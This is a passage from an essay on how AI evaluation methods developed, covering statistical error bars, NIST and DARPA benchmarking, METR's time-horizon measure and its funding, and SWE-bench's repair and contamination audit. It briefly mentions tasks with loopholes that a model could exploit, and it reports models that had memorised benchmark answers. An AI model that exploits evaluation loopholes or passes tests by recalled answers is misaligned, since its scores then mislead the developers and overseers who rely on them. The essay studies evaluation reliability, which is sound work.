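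*evalci* describes every routine in its package as decades old and says that evaluators lacked convenient software. The research view therefore has to explain why so few people used formulas that were freely available. Bean and colleagues' figure of 16% suggests that academic incentives are partly to blame. A researcher who needs a new best score to publish has little reason to calculate a margin of error that might show the improvement to be noise. Developers have a better reason to calculate one privately, since fooling themselves wastes time and money, but they have less reason to publish it beside a flattering result.

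### Public bodies take up the methods

A government body also helped to spread the use of standard errors, at about the same time as Anthropic and Meta. Miller found that Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's testing platform, was already calculating them correctly in September 2024, two months before he published his paper. Inspect's users could therefore get error bars without knowing the formula.

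NIST's contribution came later, in February 2026. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey et al., 2026) distinguished how well a model does on the exact questions in a benchmark from how well it would do on all similar questions, two things that evaluators often confuse. The 4.1-point margin in the example above applies to all similar questions. It is too wide for someone who only cares about those 500 tasks, because the choice of tasks no longer adds uncertainty. The remaining uncertainty comes from the model's own inconsistency, which the evaluator can measure by running each task several times.

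They then tested 22 AI models on three benchmarks and analysed the results with generalised linear mixed models, which estimate each AI model's ability and each question's difficulty together. This method gave more precise estimates for the broader question but required more assumptions. It also helped to find suspicious questions. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, the question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to how hard the questions were for the AI models. Different questions may be hard for people and for AI models, or the labels may be wrong.

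NIST's *New Report*, the announcement of this work, describes these statistical models as established in other fields but uncommon among AI evaluators. NIST expects the results to be useful to people who buy AI systems as well as those who build and test them, and warns that current practice can produce results that are unusable for making decisions. NIST therefore did the work partly to support decisions, but no rule required it and nobody has to adopt it.

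A month earlier, NIST had published draft guidance, also voluntary, on running automated benchmarks and asked for public comments. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* explains that the draft reflects NIST's own measurement research and its experience of testing models with leading US AI companies. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) gave NIST researchers' recent findings on the reliability of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks in several steps. NAAIMES (2026), a network of government AI institutes, has since issued its own best-practice document. For problems specific to testing agents, it refers readers to NIST's draft, a protocol from METR and academic work.

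Most of these methods started in statistics and social science, and academics and companies brought them into language model testing. Public bodies then refined them and are trying to make them standard. Any part governance demand played was mainly in spreading methods that researchers already had. This was still important, because researchers had mostly not used them on their own.

### The objection from the history of benchmarking

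The most serious problem for the research view is that a government agency made shared benchmarks the norm in speech and language research, although academics, companies and developers now treat them as their own tool.

John Pierce, an engineer and executive at Bell Labs, helped to produce a 1966 committee report that criticised research on machine translation. Three years later he criticised speech recognition more harshly, this time in his own name. He wrote that most people in the field behaved "like mad inventors or untrustworthy engineers", building elaborate systems that failed in obscure ways without anyone learning anything definite. His criticisms helped lead the US government to fund no research on either subject between 1975 and 1986.

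Charles Wayne, a programme manager at DARPA, restarted the funding in the mid-1980s with a plan that could answer Pierce's complaints. Each project would have a clearly defined task and a numerical measure of success. Everyone would use the same data, and NIST would act as a neutral judge. DARPA could then tell whether the work it funded was making progress or was what Pierce had called glamour and deceit.

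Many researchers disliked the plan, and some compared it to being back in first grade, with constant instructions and tests. But the data and the scoring rule let them test themselves, and people who had objected to two official tests a year began running their own every hour. Some groups joined the programme without funding because taking part had become valuable in itself.

Face recognition followed a similar path. NIST reported that before the government's FERET programme began in 1993, only a few face recognition methods had results on a common set of images. None of the tests met the standard NIST wanted, and nobody could make an informed comparison between methods. Researchers in both fields had the usual academic reasons to agree on a shared test, but did not do so until a government programme organised one.

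Some evidence favours research incentives. Highleyman's 1959 thesis came long before DARPA's programme, and *The Benchmarking Epistemology* notes that he sent his data by post to other researchers. At IBM, Jelinek was promoting shared tasks at about the same time as Wayne. In 1987, researchers set up a public collection of datasets at the University of California, Irvine, in response to calls from the machine learning community for a central repository.

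Researchers also remember other causes. The participants in *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past* mostly dated the rise of benchmarks to the late 1990s and early 2000s, more than a decade after Wayne's programme began. Some linked it to the arrival of statistical methods. Others said the field had become too large for people to judge each other's work through personal acquaintance. But one participant also credited DARPA, whose director from 2001, Anthony Tether, wanted to see metrics every year. Earlier grants had funded unusual ideas without requiring particular results.

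These accounts can all be partly right. IBM had its own reasons to measure speech recognition, and a growing field would eventually have needed a way to compare results. Shared benchmarks would quite likely have become common without DARPA. But neither Highleyman's thesis nor IBM's support had made them standard across the field, and DARPA's money probably brought the change forward by years, at a time when the government had stopped paying for the research altogether.

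However, DARPA was a funder and not a regulator, so the researchers it paid had every reason to get the best from their systems. A high score showed progress and could bring in more money. A developer facing a dangerous capability evaluation may prefer a low score, because a high one can mean delay and expensive safeguards. DARPA's arrangement might therefore work badly for biological risks, even though it worked well for speech recognition.

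Advocates of governance can draw from the episode the more limited lesson that a funder with good reason to distrust applicants made a whole field adopt a method it had neglected. Supporters of the research view can reply that the method lasted because researchers found it useful. By 2017, an annual workshop on speech and language technology could run entirely on industry funding, and shared tasks and public rankings had become routine across machine learning.

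NIST has revived part of the older arrangement. In July 2026, it launched a programme that tests AI models on data their developers cannot see, at first in quantum science, genomics and public safety. MeriTalk's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program* reports that NIST will supply common data, metrics and scoring. Outside experts can submit datasets to learn how leading models perform on them, and developers can submit models to learn how they compare with others. Participation is voluntary, so if many developers join mainly to learn how good their models are, that will support the research view.

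### When sellers forbid testing

The commercial part of this view also assumes that customers are free to test what they buy, but sellers don't always want them to. *The Law of Evaluation* (Ho, Martin and Tagal, 2026) describes a law school that was about to license a new AI product from a fast-growing start-up. The school had experts in AI governance and a standing committee on AI, but the contract barred it from carrying out any "test or review" of the system. The company removed the restriction after last-minute negotiations.

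This is a single case, and Ho and colleagues do not name the school or the company. They suggest the clause may have been standard wording that nobody at the company had thought much about. The company's willingness to drop it shows that a buyer with some bargaining power and a lawyer who reads the contract can get the right to test. But a smaller customer might not notice the clause or be able to negotiate. If such terms are common, sellers can choose which results the public sees, and customers' doubts will do little to improve the tests.

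Buyers who are free to test may not test rigorously either. Ho and colleagues cite press reports about a leading American law firm that spent more than a year trying out an AI assistant for its lawyers, apparently without rigorously measuring whether it made them more productive or the firm more profitable. Product teams like those in *More than Marketing?* may be unusually demanding because they have to make a model work for their own customers. A firm that buys an AI product partly to look modern has less reason to check whether it works.

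US federal agencies are under stricter rules. The White House budget office requires them to test high-impact AI systems under realistic conditions before use and to keep monitoring them afterwards. Agencies must also ensure that their contracts allow this, so a clause like the law school's would conflict with the requirements. These rules concern whether a system works properly for the agency that bought it, not whether a model could help someone build a weapon. They also apply only to the government's own purchases, so a private school or law firm must still negotiate its own right to test.

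## The view that organisations founded to measure risk drove them

The third view credits many of the recent advances to evaluators who build tests because they want to know how dangerous AI systems are, whether or not a customer, a journal or a regulator has asked. These evaluators work mostly in charities and public institutes, funded by donors and taxpayers.

METR is the clearest example. Its founder, Beth Barnes, said in the AXRP podcast interview *AI Evaluations with Beth Barnes* (2024) that its basic mission was to "have the world not be taken by surprise by dangerous AI stuff happening". At the time, METR mostly tested what models could do. Barnes said it would work on whichever evaluation did most to justify the belief that AI systems were safe, which might later mean testing whether people could keep a model under control.

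### A dispute about METR's purpose

Barnes gave a similar account in 2026, during an online discussion of Anthropic's decision to loosen its Responsible Scaling Policy. She wrote that METR tries to keep assessing how dangerous current and near-future AI systems are, and does the research this requires. She wanted METR to explain rather than persuade. In her view, an independent group of experts could find problems that companies had missed, and if politicians later became more willing to act, METR could help them respond sensibly. She thought these aims had always been much the same, though she said she might once have put more emphasis on conditional commitments.

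A critic in the same discussion thought those commitments had mattered much more. The critic had assessed both METR and Apollo Research for grants, and remembered if-then commitments as central to the case for funding them and to conversations with prospective staff. They guessed that about 60% of the AI safety field's talent and funding had gone into plans that relied on evaluations and commitments, and called the effort a huge waste. On this account, METR returned to informing the public only after the commitments had disappointed, and by then it had already gained much of its money and staff because of hopes for governance.

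The 60% figure is one critic's impression. The critic first said that most safety work at Anthropic revolved around its policy, then cut the estimate to between 15% and 20% when Karnofsky objected. Karnofsky also said that the emphasis on evaluations came before if-then commitments and had attracted more resources at almost every point since. Another participant thought METR and Apollo Research had moved away from the commitments strategy at least a year earlier.

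Barnes denied that METR had drawn many people away from other safety research. She said that only two or three of its staff had previously held full-time technical jobs in AI safety. After someone listed more than a dozen staff with earlier ties to the field, she accepted that she had overstated the point. The person who made the list believed that many of them would otherwise have worked on a related project. If so, some of METR's methods might have appeared elsewhere without it.

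Karnofsky is probably right about the order of events, since METR was already an evaluation organisation when it proposed responsible scaling policies in 2023. But the critic's main point is about the money and people that came afterwards, and that order does not explain why donors gave.

### Who pays

METR's first large institutional grant came through the Audacious Project, a funding initiative housed at the conference organisation TED. According to METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024), the initiative raised about $38 million for Canary, a joint project between METR and RAND to develop evaluations and use them to monitor AI systems for dangerous capabilities. About $17 million of this was for METR.

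The grant's stated purpose fits Barnes's account, because someone who only wanted to know about the danger would pay for the same thing. Its timing fits the critic's account equally well, because METR announced the grant in October 2024, a year after the first frontier safety framework, when donors could already expect companies to act on the results.

METR's listed donors now include the Pew Charitable Trusts, Schmidt Sciences, individuals from the trading firm Jane Street, and the UK AI Security Institute. It refuses donations from employees of frontier AI companies and has not accepted funding from the companies. A small part of its income comes from a contract to help the European AI Office assess the risk of people losing control of AI systems.

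Donors can pay for better methods, but they cannot make a company share its evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. It gives METR's main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the material could help other developers move faster. METR had kept the right to disclose that redactions had been made and whether its findings depended on them, so readers know roughly what is missing but cannot check the reasoning. A law could require a company to show such evidence to an inspector.

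### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's best-known method is the time horizon. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) defined a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task it has a 50% chance of completing, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person, not how long the AI system works. AI agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

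The original 170 tasks came from three collections. HCAST supplied 97 software tasks that take people between a minute and 30 hours. RE-Bench, METR's set of eight-hour AI research tasks, supplied seven. METR wrote another 66 that take one to 30 seconds, so that it could include models too weak to do anything longer. One three-second task is to identify which of four files is a shell script, and one eight-hour task is to speed up a program that tests trading strategies by a factor of 30.

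METR then paid professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to do the tasks. Their more than 800 attempts took 2,529 hours in total. For each task, METR used the geometric mean of the successful times, which is less affected by one very slow person than an ordinary average is. If three people take 30, 60 and 120 minutes, the geometric mean is 60 minutes and the ordinary average is 70. METR's researchers estimated the times for 21 tasks that nobody had timed.

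Next, each model attempted each task about eight times. Every attempt counted as a success or a failure, and where a task allowed partial credit, METR set the pass mark at a level that represented human performance. It then fitted this curve to each model's results:

p = σ(β(log h − log t))

Here p is the model's chance of success, t is the time the task takes people, and σ is a function that converts any number into a probability. The fitting procedure finds h, which is the time horizon, and β, which describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the two logarithms cancel, and because σ(0) is 0.5, the predicted chance of success is 50%.

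Suppose the fitted curve for a hypothetical model has an h of 60 minutes and a β of 0.8, using natural logarithms. For a 15-minute task, log 60 minus log 15 is 1.39. Multiplying by 0.8 gives 1.11, which σ converts to a 75% chance of success. A four-hour task is four times as long as the 60-minute horizon, so the difference is −1.39 and the chance is 25%.

The same curve gives the task length at which the model succeeds 80% of the time. This model's 80% horizon is about 11 minutes, less than a fifth of its 50% horizon. Kwa and colleagues found similar gaps in real models, whose 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons. A model with a one-hour 50% horizon may therefore be unreliable at half-hour jobs.

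A 50% success rate can also hide large differences between tasks of the same length. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the web page where it posts new results, gives GPT-5 as an example. METR first estimated GPT-5's horizon at a little over two hours. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, the model always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and sometimes succeeded on the rest.

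### The models outgrow the tasks

Kwa and colleagues estimated that the horizon had grown from two seconds for GPT-2, released in 2019, to 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3 in 2025, doubling roughly every seven months. The figure for any one model was uncertain, but they had more confidence in the trend, because an unusually easy or hard set of tasks would shift all the models' results together.

In January 2026, METR (2026) expanded the set to 228 tasks and raised the number lasting at least eight hours from 14 to 31. It also repaired or removed tasks that had confusing instructions, scoring errors or loopholes that a model could exploit. The doubling time since 2024 was 89 days with the new set and 109 days with the old one. Some estimates for individual models changed much more. GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 to 214 minutes, and an early GPT-4 version's fell from 8.5 to 3.6 minutes, although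 neither model had changed. METR also disclosed that people had completed only five of the 31 longest tasks under timed conditions, and the lengths of the other 26 were estimated.

By February, METR described even this larger set as nearly saturated. Lee (2026) noted in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR's estimate of the task length at which Claude Opus 4.6 succeeds half the time was 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. Such an estimate is precise only if the model fails enough of the tasks, and Opus 4.6 could do some of the hardest ones. David Rein of METR wrote, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it". In May, METR added a notice that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks.

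METR published its next set of tests in November, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The new tasks are much longer and more open-ended, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review. In one task, AI models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. In another, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

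Tasks like these are expensive because someone has to grade the answers. METR chose them because a model's judgment affects whether it could automate AI research, which METR regards as a source of risk. A company with a coding product has less reason to pay philosophers to grade its model's opinions.

### What critics say about the time horizon

Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that the tasks are too artificial, and the people who did them too few and too closely connected to METR, for the results to show whether AI will replace most office work. METR had already acknowledged that its tasks were artificial. The tasks have clear instructions and automatic scoring, involve no other people, and rarely penalise mistakes. In a note for METR (2026), Thomas Kwa, a main author of the original paper, agreed that people often overstate the precision of the measurements and draw conclusions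 the evidence does not fully support.

A task's measured length also depends on who is timed. Kwa and colleagues timed two groups fixing problems in METR's own software, and outside contractors took between 5 and 18 times as long as its regular maintainers. The AI agents' results were consistent with the contractors' times but worse than the maintainers' times predicted. A one-hour horizon therefore refers to tasks that take someone new to the job an hour but might take an experienced employee only ten minutes.

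The formula for METR's curve treats every tenfold increase in the time a task takes a human as an equal step in difficulty for an AI system. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026), two statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley, dropped this assumption and analysed the results of 26 AI systems on METR's 228 tasks. They found that difficulty hardly changes between 2 and 30 minutes but rises steadily elsewhere. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. Nguyen and Fithian used METR's results to improve on its method, as academics often do with each other's work.

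Companies may have the best evidence on whether the time horizon reflects ordinary work. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares METR's chart, and forecasts that extend it, with data from OpenAI and Google about how their staff use AI. He concludes that in real jobs AI can handle only much shorter tasks than the charts suggest, and that the gap is growing. He credits METR with understanding the problem and trying to fix it. METR cannot easily collect this kind of workplace data because it doesn't have thousands of engineers using AI every day.

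### Would someone else have built it?

Kwa and colleagues gave both governance and research reasons for their work. They pointed out that many AI developers had promised to base safeguards on what their models could do, and that governance needs reliable measurements. They also wanted to solve a general research problem. Models quickly reach top scores on individual benchmarks, so nobody had a good way to compare GPT-2 with a model released six years later.

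Most parts of METR's method already existed. Kwa and colleagues credit Ngo with the idea of describing AI ability in terms of human time, and mention similar ideas from Carlsmith and from Cotra, who now works at METR. The method's curve is adapted from item response theory, a family of methods for analysing human test results. Human time estimates were also available for SWE-bench Verified, a checked selection of SWE-bench's programming problems, so an academic could have applied the method to it without METR. When Kwa and colleagues did this, they found a doubling time of about 70 days.

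Other organisations would probably not have paid professionals for 2,529 hours of work. The attempts were expensive, and the many that failed did not count towards the average times. An academic could publish a new benchmark for much less, and a company that only wanted to improve its own model would not need results for GPT-2. The time horizon is therefore good evidence for the third view, although the human timings support it more strongly than the idea or the statistics do.

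No rule set METR's testing schedule either. METR gives priority to evaluations that help people assess the risks of AI systems acting on their own, but it also tests models to answer research questions or "just out of curiosity". Once a model is public, METR's staff publish an estimate they can stand behind. They have also applied the approach to nine other benchmarks and found generally similar rates of improvement. These benchmarks included tests of robotics, mathematics and self-driving cars, which have little to do with the thresholds in frontier safety frameworks.

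### Governments as builders

Like METR, public institutes want to understand the risks, but they have official status, more staff and easier access to other governments. *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, an article on the OECD's AI policy website, counts eleven jurisdictions that have set up bodies to test AI models since Britain and the United States founded theirs in 2023.

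The UK AI Security Institute's most widely used contribution is probably Inspect, the free software that already calculated standard errors correctly in 2024. Such software gives a model its task and tools, records what it does and scores the result. METR developed its own program, Vivaria, in 2023 but switched to Inspect in time for its January 2026 results. METR also built Hawk, its platform for running large numbers of tests on AI agents, on Inspect.

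Before relying on Inspect, METR ran five models on the original tasks with both Inspect and Vivaria. GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better with Vivaria, which METR attributed to slightly better elicitation. GPT-4o's horizon was about nine minutes with Vivaria and six with Inspect. When METR compared three models on its newer set of tasks, the differences were very small. Better model performance was therefore not the reason METR switched to Inspect.

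Even when a private program is better, a shared one lets researchers rerun each other's tests more easily, and a fault that one group finds can be fixed for everyone. An AI company could have released such software, but its rivals might have hesitated to depend on it. A charity could also have done so, as METR did with Vivaria. The British government made a common tool available, but evaluators would have had similar software without it.

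The institutes have also changed how they describe their joint work. In November 2024, nine countries and the European Union formed the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. It is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which issued the NAAIMES guidance on best practice. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, the network has refocused on the science of evaluation.

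Its members met in San Diego in 2025, alongside the NeurIPS conference. They agreed that evaluators should decide what a test is for before they build it, report their uncertainty, check their results for faults and explain their methods well enough for others to repeat them. University researchers with no interest in dangerous capabilities could accept all of these practices.

The members and the AI companies did not settle whether evaluations should start from a risk model, a theory of how what is being tested could lead to real harm. Some attendees pointed out that evaluators do not always measure risk, for example when they run a model on a public benchmark. METR would find it hard to justify much of its work without a risk model. If the network emphasises risk less, its members may produce better measurements of AI in general without improving tests for the most dangerous capabilities.

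### Does this count as governance demand?

If governance demand means that a law, a public commitment or an official decision depends on the result, METR's contract with the European AI Office qualifies, because the office needs the help to apply the AI Act. METR's time horizon measure does not qualify, because nobody required it and METR would have published the figures whether or not a company or government acted on them. Inspect does not qualify either, because evaluators can use other tools.

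US government testing is harder to classify. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of NIST, has agreements to test models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and xAI, and a June 2026 executive order created a framework for testing frontier models. Both are voluntary, so they create governance demand in the strict sense only if the government or a company uses the results to make decisions, such as whether to delay a release.

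A broader definition would include any work whose funders hoped that governments or companies would eventually use it. The time horizon, Inspect and the network's guidance would probably qualify, and the Canary grant might too. If the critic of METR is right about why people gave money and changed jobs, governance would deserve credit for much of the work described in this section.

However, the broader definition supports the defenders' reply less than it first seems to. Karnofsky argued that people would improve the tests by using them for real decisions. Donors who funded the time horizon in the hope that it would inform later decisions were responding to expected use rather than actual use, and METR improved its tasks mainly because models had mastered the old ones. Policymakers could have gotten the same benefit by funding METR directly, without asking any company to rely on an immature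 test.

Early in 2026, Anthropic gave up its promise to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models. METR still went on to build longer, harder tasks and published results from them in November. This suggests that METR's interest in the work did not depend on that promise. The evidence is weak, however, because METR already had its grant money by then and the European and Californian laws were still in force.

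## A coding benchmark traced through academic, safety and commercial use

SWE-bench is a useful test of the three views because academics built it, OpenAI repaired it for a safety framework, and AI developers then used it to advertise new models.

*SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) gave ordinary research reasons for creating the benchmark. Language models had mastered many older tests, and the usual coding benchmarks, such as HumanEval, mostly required a few self-contained lines of code. The researchers wanted harder tasks that were closer to programmers' work.

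Jimenez and colleagues found these tasks on GitHub, a website where programmers store and discuss code. Programmers call a bug report or feature request an issue. Someone who has written a fix submits it as a pull request, and the project's maintainers decide whether to merge it into their code. Jimenez and colleagues collected about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects and kept the merged ones that resolved an issue and changed the project's tests. They also required at least one of those tests to fail before the fix and pass after it, which left 2,294 tasks.

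### How a task is scored

The model receives the text of the issue and the project's code as it stood before the fix. On average, the code has about 438,000 lines, of which the human programmer changed about 33. The model writes its own changes without seeing the tests.

The evaluator then applies the model's changes and runs two groups of tests. Tests that failed before the human fix check whether the problem is gone, and tests that passed both before and after it check whether the model has broken anything else. A task counts as resolved only if every test passes, and the model's score is the percentage of tasks it resolves. In 2023 the best model, Claude 2, resolved 1.96%.

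Nearly all the evidence about the benchmark's origin favors the research view. The US National Science Foundation and Oracle, a software company, supported the work, and neither needed the scores to decide whether to release a model. The paper appeared in October 2023, a month after Anthropic published its first safety framework, so it can hardly have been a response to that framework. Other researchers were already extending HumanEval to more programming languages and larger pieces of code. Somebody would probably have built a harder coding benchmark soon, though perhaps not one that used whole projects.

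### The faults and the repair

Companies quickly took an interest in SWE-bench. *AutoCodeRover* (2024), which presents an early coding agent, mentions the commercial agent Devin among the first attempts at SWE-bench Lite, a selection of 300 of the benchmark's more self-contained tasks. By the summer of 2024, Amazon and IBM also had results on SWE-bench Lite.

*Agentless* (Xia, Deng and colleagues, 2024) classified all 300 Lite tasks by hand and found that 10% did not give enough information to solve them. Some tasks unfairly required an error message whose exact wording the issue never mentioned. Others were too easy, with the issue containing the exact fix in 4.3% of the tasks. Xia and colleagues removed the problem tasks to make a stricter set.

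OpenAI published a much larger repair in August 2024. *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) begins with the company's Preparedness Framework, which then had a risk category called Model Autonomy. The ability to complete software tasks unaided was a key part of the category's "Medium" level, and OpenAI was concerned that impossible tasks would lead it to underestimate this ability. For example, the issue in one task described a function that ignored one of its settings. To pass, a model had to add a warning with the exact wording the maintainers had chosen in a discussion it could not see.

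OpenAI worked with the benchmark's creators and 93 software developers, who examined 1,699 randomly chosen tasks. Three developers independently labelled each task from 0 to 3 for how unclear the description was and how likely the tests were to reject a correct solution. OpenAI used the highest of the three labels and discarded any task with a 2 or a 3, or with another major fault. The developers flagged unclear descriptions in 38.3% of the tasks and unfair tests in 61.1%, and OpenAI discarded 68.3% overall.

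That left about 540 tasks, from which OpenAI chose 500 for SWE-bench Verified, keeping as many of the longest ones as it could. One developer's objection was enough to remove a task, so OpenAI acknowledged that it had probably removed some good ones. GPT-4o scored 16% on the original benchmark and 33.2% on the new one. Both tests used Agentless, the software that Xia and colleagues had written to guide a model through the tasks.

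### Telling impossible tasks from hard ones

A doubled score does not prove that the repair worked, because removing hard tasks also raises scores. Evaluators need hard tasks to separate strong models from weak ones, whereas impossible tasks only lower every model's score.

Suppose a benchmark has 60 easy tasks and 40 hard ones, and a model solves 30 of the easy ones and 4 of the hard ones, for a score of 34%. If someone removes 20 hard tasks at random, the model should still solve about 2 of the remaining 20, and its score rises to about 32 out of 80, or 40%. If someone instead removes 20 impossible tasks that were labelled easy, the model keeps all 34 successes and scores 42.5%. The two scores are similar, but removing the hard tasks leaves the model's success rates at 50% on easy tasks and about 10% on hard ones, while removing the impossible tasks raises its success rate on easy tasks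 to 75%.

OpenAI made the same comparison. It sorted the tasks into bands by how long its developers had estimated each would take an experienced engineer if the task were fair. Scores within the bands rose once tasks were discarded, as they should if those tasks were impossible. SWE-bench Lite was mostly just easier than the original benchmark, since scores within each band were about the same on both.

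The evidence is clearest for the two easiest bands and weak for long tasks, because only 45 of the 500 tasks were expected to take more than an hour. Within a band, a vaguely worded task may also be harder than a clear one but still solvable. Some of GPT-4o's gain could therefore still come from easier tasks.

### Did the safety framework cause the repair?

Olivia Watkins of OpenAI gave the same reason for the repair 18 months later, in Latent Space's February 2026 podcast interview *The End of SWE-Bench Verified*. She said staff noticed the faults when they considered SWE-bench for the Preparedness Framework. The company then created Verified as part of its work on model autonomy. The date fits this account, since the framework came first. The funding is weaker evidence of motive, because OpenAI, which paid for the reviewers, also sells coding tools.

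A commercial explanation is also plausible. Customers were starting to buy coding agents, rivals were publishing scores, and the best-known test made every model look worse than it was. According to Xia and colleagues, OpenAI used their software to showcase the coding performance of GPT-4o, and then its o1 models, on Verified. Mechanize, a vendor in this market, argues that developers who spend heavily on running a test should not save money on its tasks. Mechanize has an obvious interest in saying so, but the argument applies to any developer that wants to know whether its model is improving.

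The repair doesn't show which motive drove it, because both called for the same correction. Impossible tasks can hide a dangerous ability, which is why someone assessing risk wants to remove them, and a sales team wants them gone because they make a good product look bad. An expensive repair that made OpenAI's own model look riskier but no more useful would be stronger evidence of governance demand.

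Without the framework, somebody would probably still have cleaned up SWE-bench. Xia and colleagues had published a filtered version a month earlier, and OpenAI described their paper as concurrent work. But they had checked 300 tasks, while OpenAI paid for at least 5,097 reviews by professionals. Mia Glaese, an OpenAI vice president who worked on Verified, said the reviews were demanding because a developer had to understand each fix in the context of its project. Few academic groups could have afforded this, but another AI company could have, perhaps within a year or two. The framework therefore probably affected the timing and thoroughness of the repair more than whether it happened.

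In its acknowledgements, OpenAI thanks Tao Lin, "who initially pointed out many of these issues" with the benchmark, but does not give an employer. *Tao Roa Lin*, an entry in a database of computer science authors, lists affiliations with METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, and includes METR's paper on time horizons. This is probably the same person. If so, the case partly supports the third view, because someone from an organisation founded to measure risk identified many of the problems that OpenAI later paid to fix.

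### A standard figure in model launches

At first, OpenAI used Verified much as it had said it would. It reported o1's score of 40.9% alongside its tests of model autonomy. The *o3-mini System Card*, published in January 2025, rated o3-mini Medium for Model Autonomy. Later that year, OpenAI released o3 and o4-mini under a revised framework that no longer had this category. The nearest was AI Self-improvement. Coding remained relevant, but OpenAI had dropped the Model Autonomy category less than a year after repairing the benchmark for it.

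Other companies also adopted the benchmark for safety. Anthropic listed a "hard subset" of Verified among its autonomy evaluations for Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, and later listed it under the evaluations required by its Responsible Scaling Policy. Advocates of if-then commitments hoped for this kind of spread.

Commercial use was far more visible. When Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4.1, *Claude Opus 4.1 boosts AI coding and research with 64K context* (Buntz, 2025) reported in its opening paragraph that the model had scored 74.5% on Verified. Buyers could easily understand the score, and developers could calculate it without paying anyone to read the code. No framework obliged companies to announce it, so research incentives explain this part of the benchmark's success better than governance demand does.

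The advertised scores were less comparable than they looked. *SWE-bench Verified*, a page by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, notes that OpenAI tested GPT-5 on 477 of the 500 tasks and Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 3.7 on 489, because some tasks would not run reliably on their systems. Epoch uses 484. It calculates that omitting the other 16 could change a score by at most 3.2 points, and usually far less, but by early 2026 companies were promoting gains of a tenth of a point.

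A high score also did not mean that a model's code was good enough to use. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), project maintainers reviewed solutions that had passed the tests and would have rejected roughly half of them, even after METR allowed for inconsistency in the maintainers' decisions. METR did not treat this as a fundamental limit on the models' abilities, because the models could not revise their work after feedback as a human programmer would. Jimenez and colleagues had warned in 2023 that passing tests did not guarantee reliable code.

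### The February 2026 audit

By early 2026 the best score on Verified had risen only six points in six months, to 80.9%. OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the tasks explained the slow progress. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports the company's audit of the 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked any problem they found.

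They judged 59.4% of these tasks flawed. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests demanded details that a correct solution did not need, such as a function with a particular name. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features the description left out. One task described a single bug, but its tests also covered two others fixed in the same pull request. Another 5.1% had other faults.

The 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI deliberately chose tasks that o3 had trouble with. It comes to about 82 tasks, or 16.4% of the 500. If those 82 are impossible to solve fairly and the other 418 are sound, the highest attainable score is:

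(500 − 82) / 500 = 83.6%

On these assumptions, the leading model was less than three points from the maximum. Epoch AI had estimated in June 2025 that only 5% to 10% of the tasks were faulty, which would have put the maximum between 90% and 95%. According to Latent Space, SWE-bench's original authors put it between 87% and 95%.

A model can pass a flawed task if it guesses or remembers what the tests require, so 83.6% is not a strict limit. A commenter in the online discussion *Claude Mythos System Card Preview* notes that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview scored 93.9%, which is about 51 more tasks than a score of 83.6%. The score alone doesn't show whether the model was very good at guessing what the maintainers wanted, whether it had seen the answers, or whether OpenAI's reviewers were too quick to call some tasks unfair.

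### Training on the answers

Contamination means a model has seen test questions or their answers during training. SWE-bench is especially prone to it because its tasks come from public code that developers also train models on. OpenAI had warned about this when it released SWE-bench Verified.

Watkins said staff first saw the problem in OpenAI's own model. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that staff considered nearly impossible, which accounted for 6.2 points of its score. For one task, the tests required a setting called "edit_only" that the task description did not specify. The model's written reasoning mentioned that a later version of the software might have added a setting by that name.

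OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for up to 15 turns per task. GPT-5 had the correct fix and prompted the other model to reveal it, while a further model checked that GPT-5's prompts hadn't given too much away. All three models could reproduce parts of some tasks or fixes. Google's Gemini 3 Flash, given little more than a task's identification number, reproduced details of the problem and the exact change to the code.

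This is strong evidence that the models had seen some of the tasks, but weaker evidence of how much that raised their scores, because OpenAI published striking examples rather than an estimate for each model. Press (2026), who helped create the benchmark, disputes that public data makes such tests invalid. He points out that models scored close to zero at first, although the answers were already public. Jimenez and colleagues had also found that most early models did about as well on tasks from before 2023 as on later ones. But models released after the benchmark became famous may have had many more chances to learn its answers.

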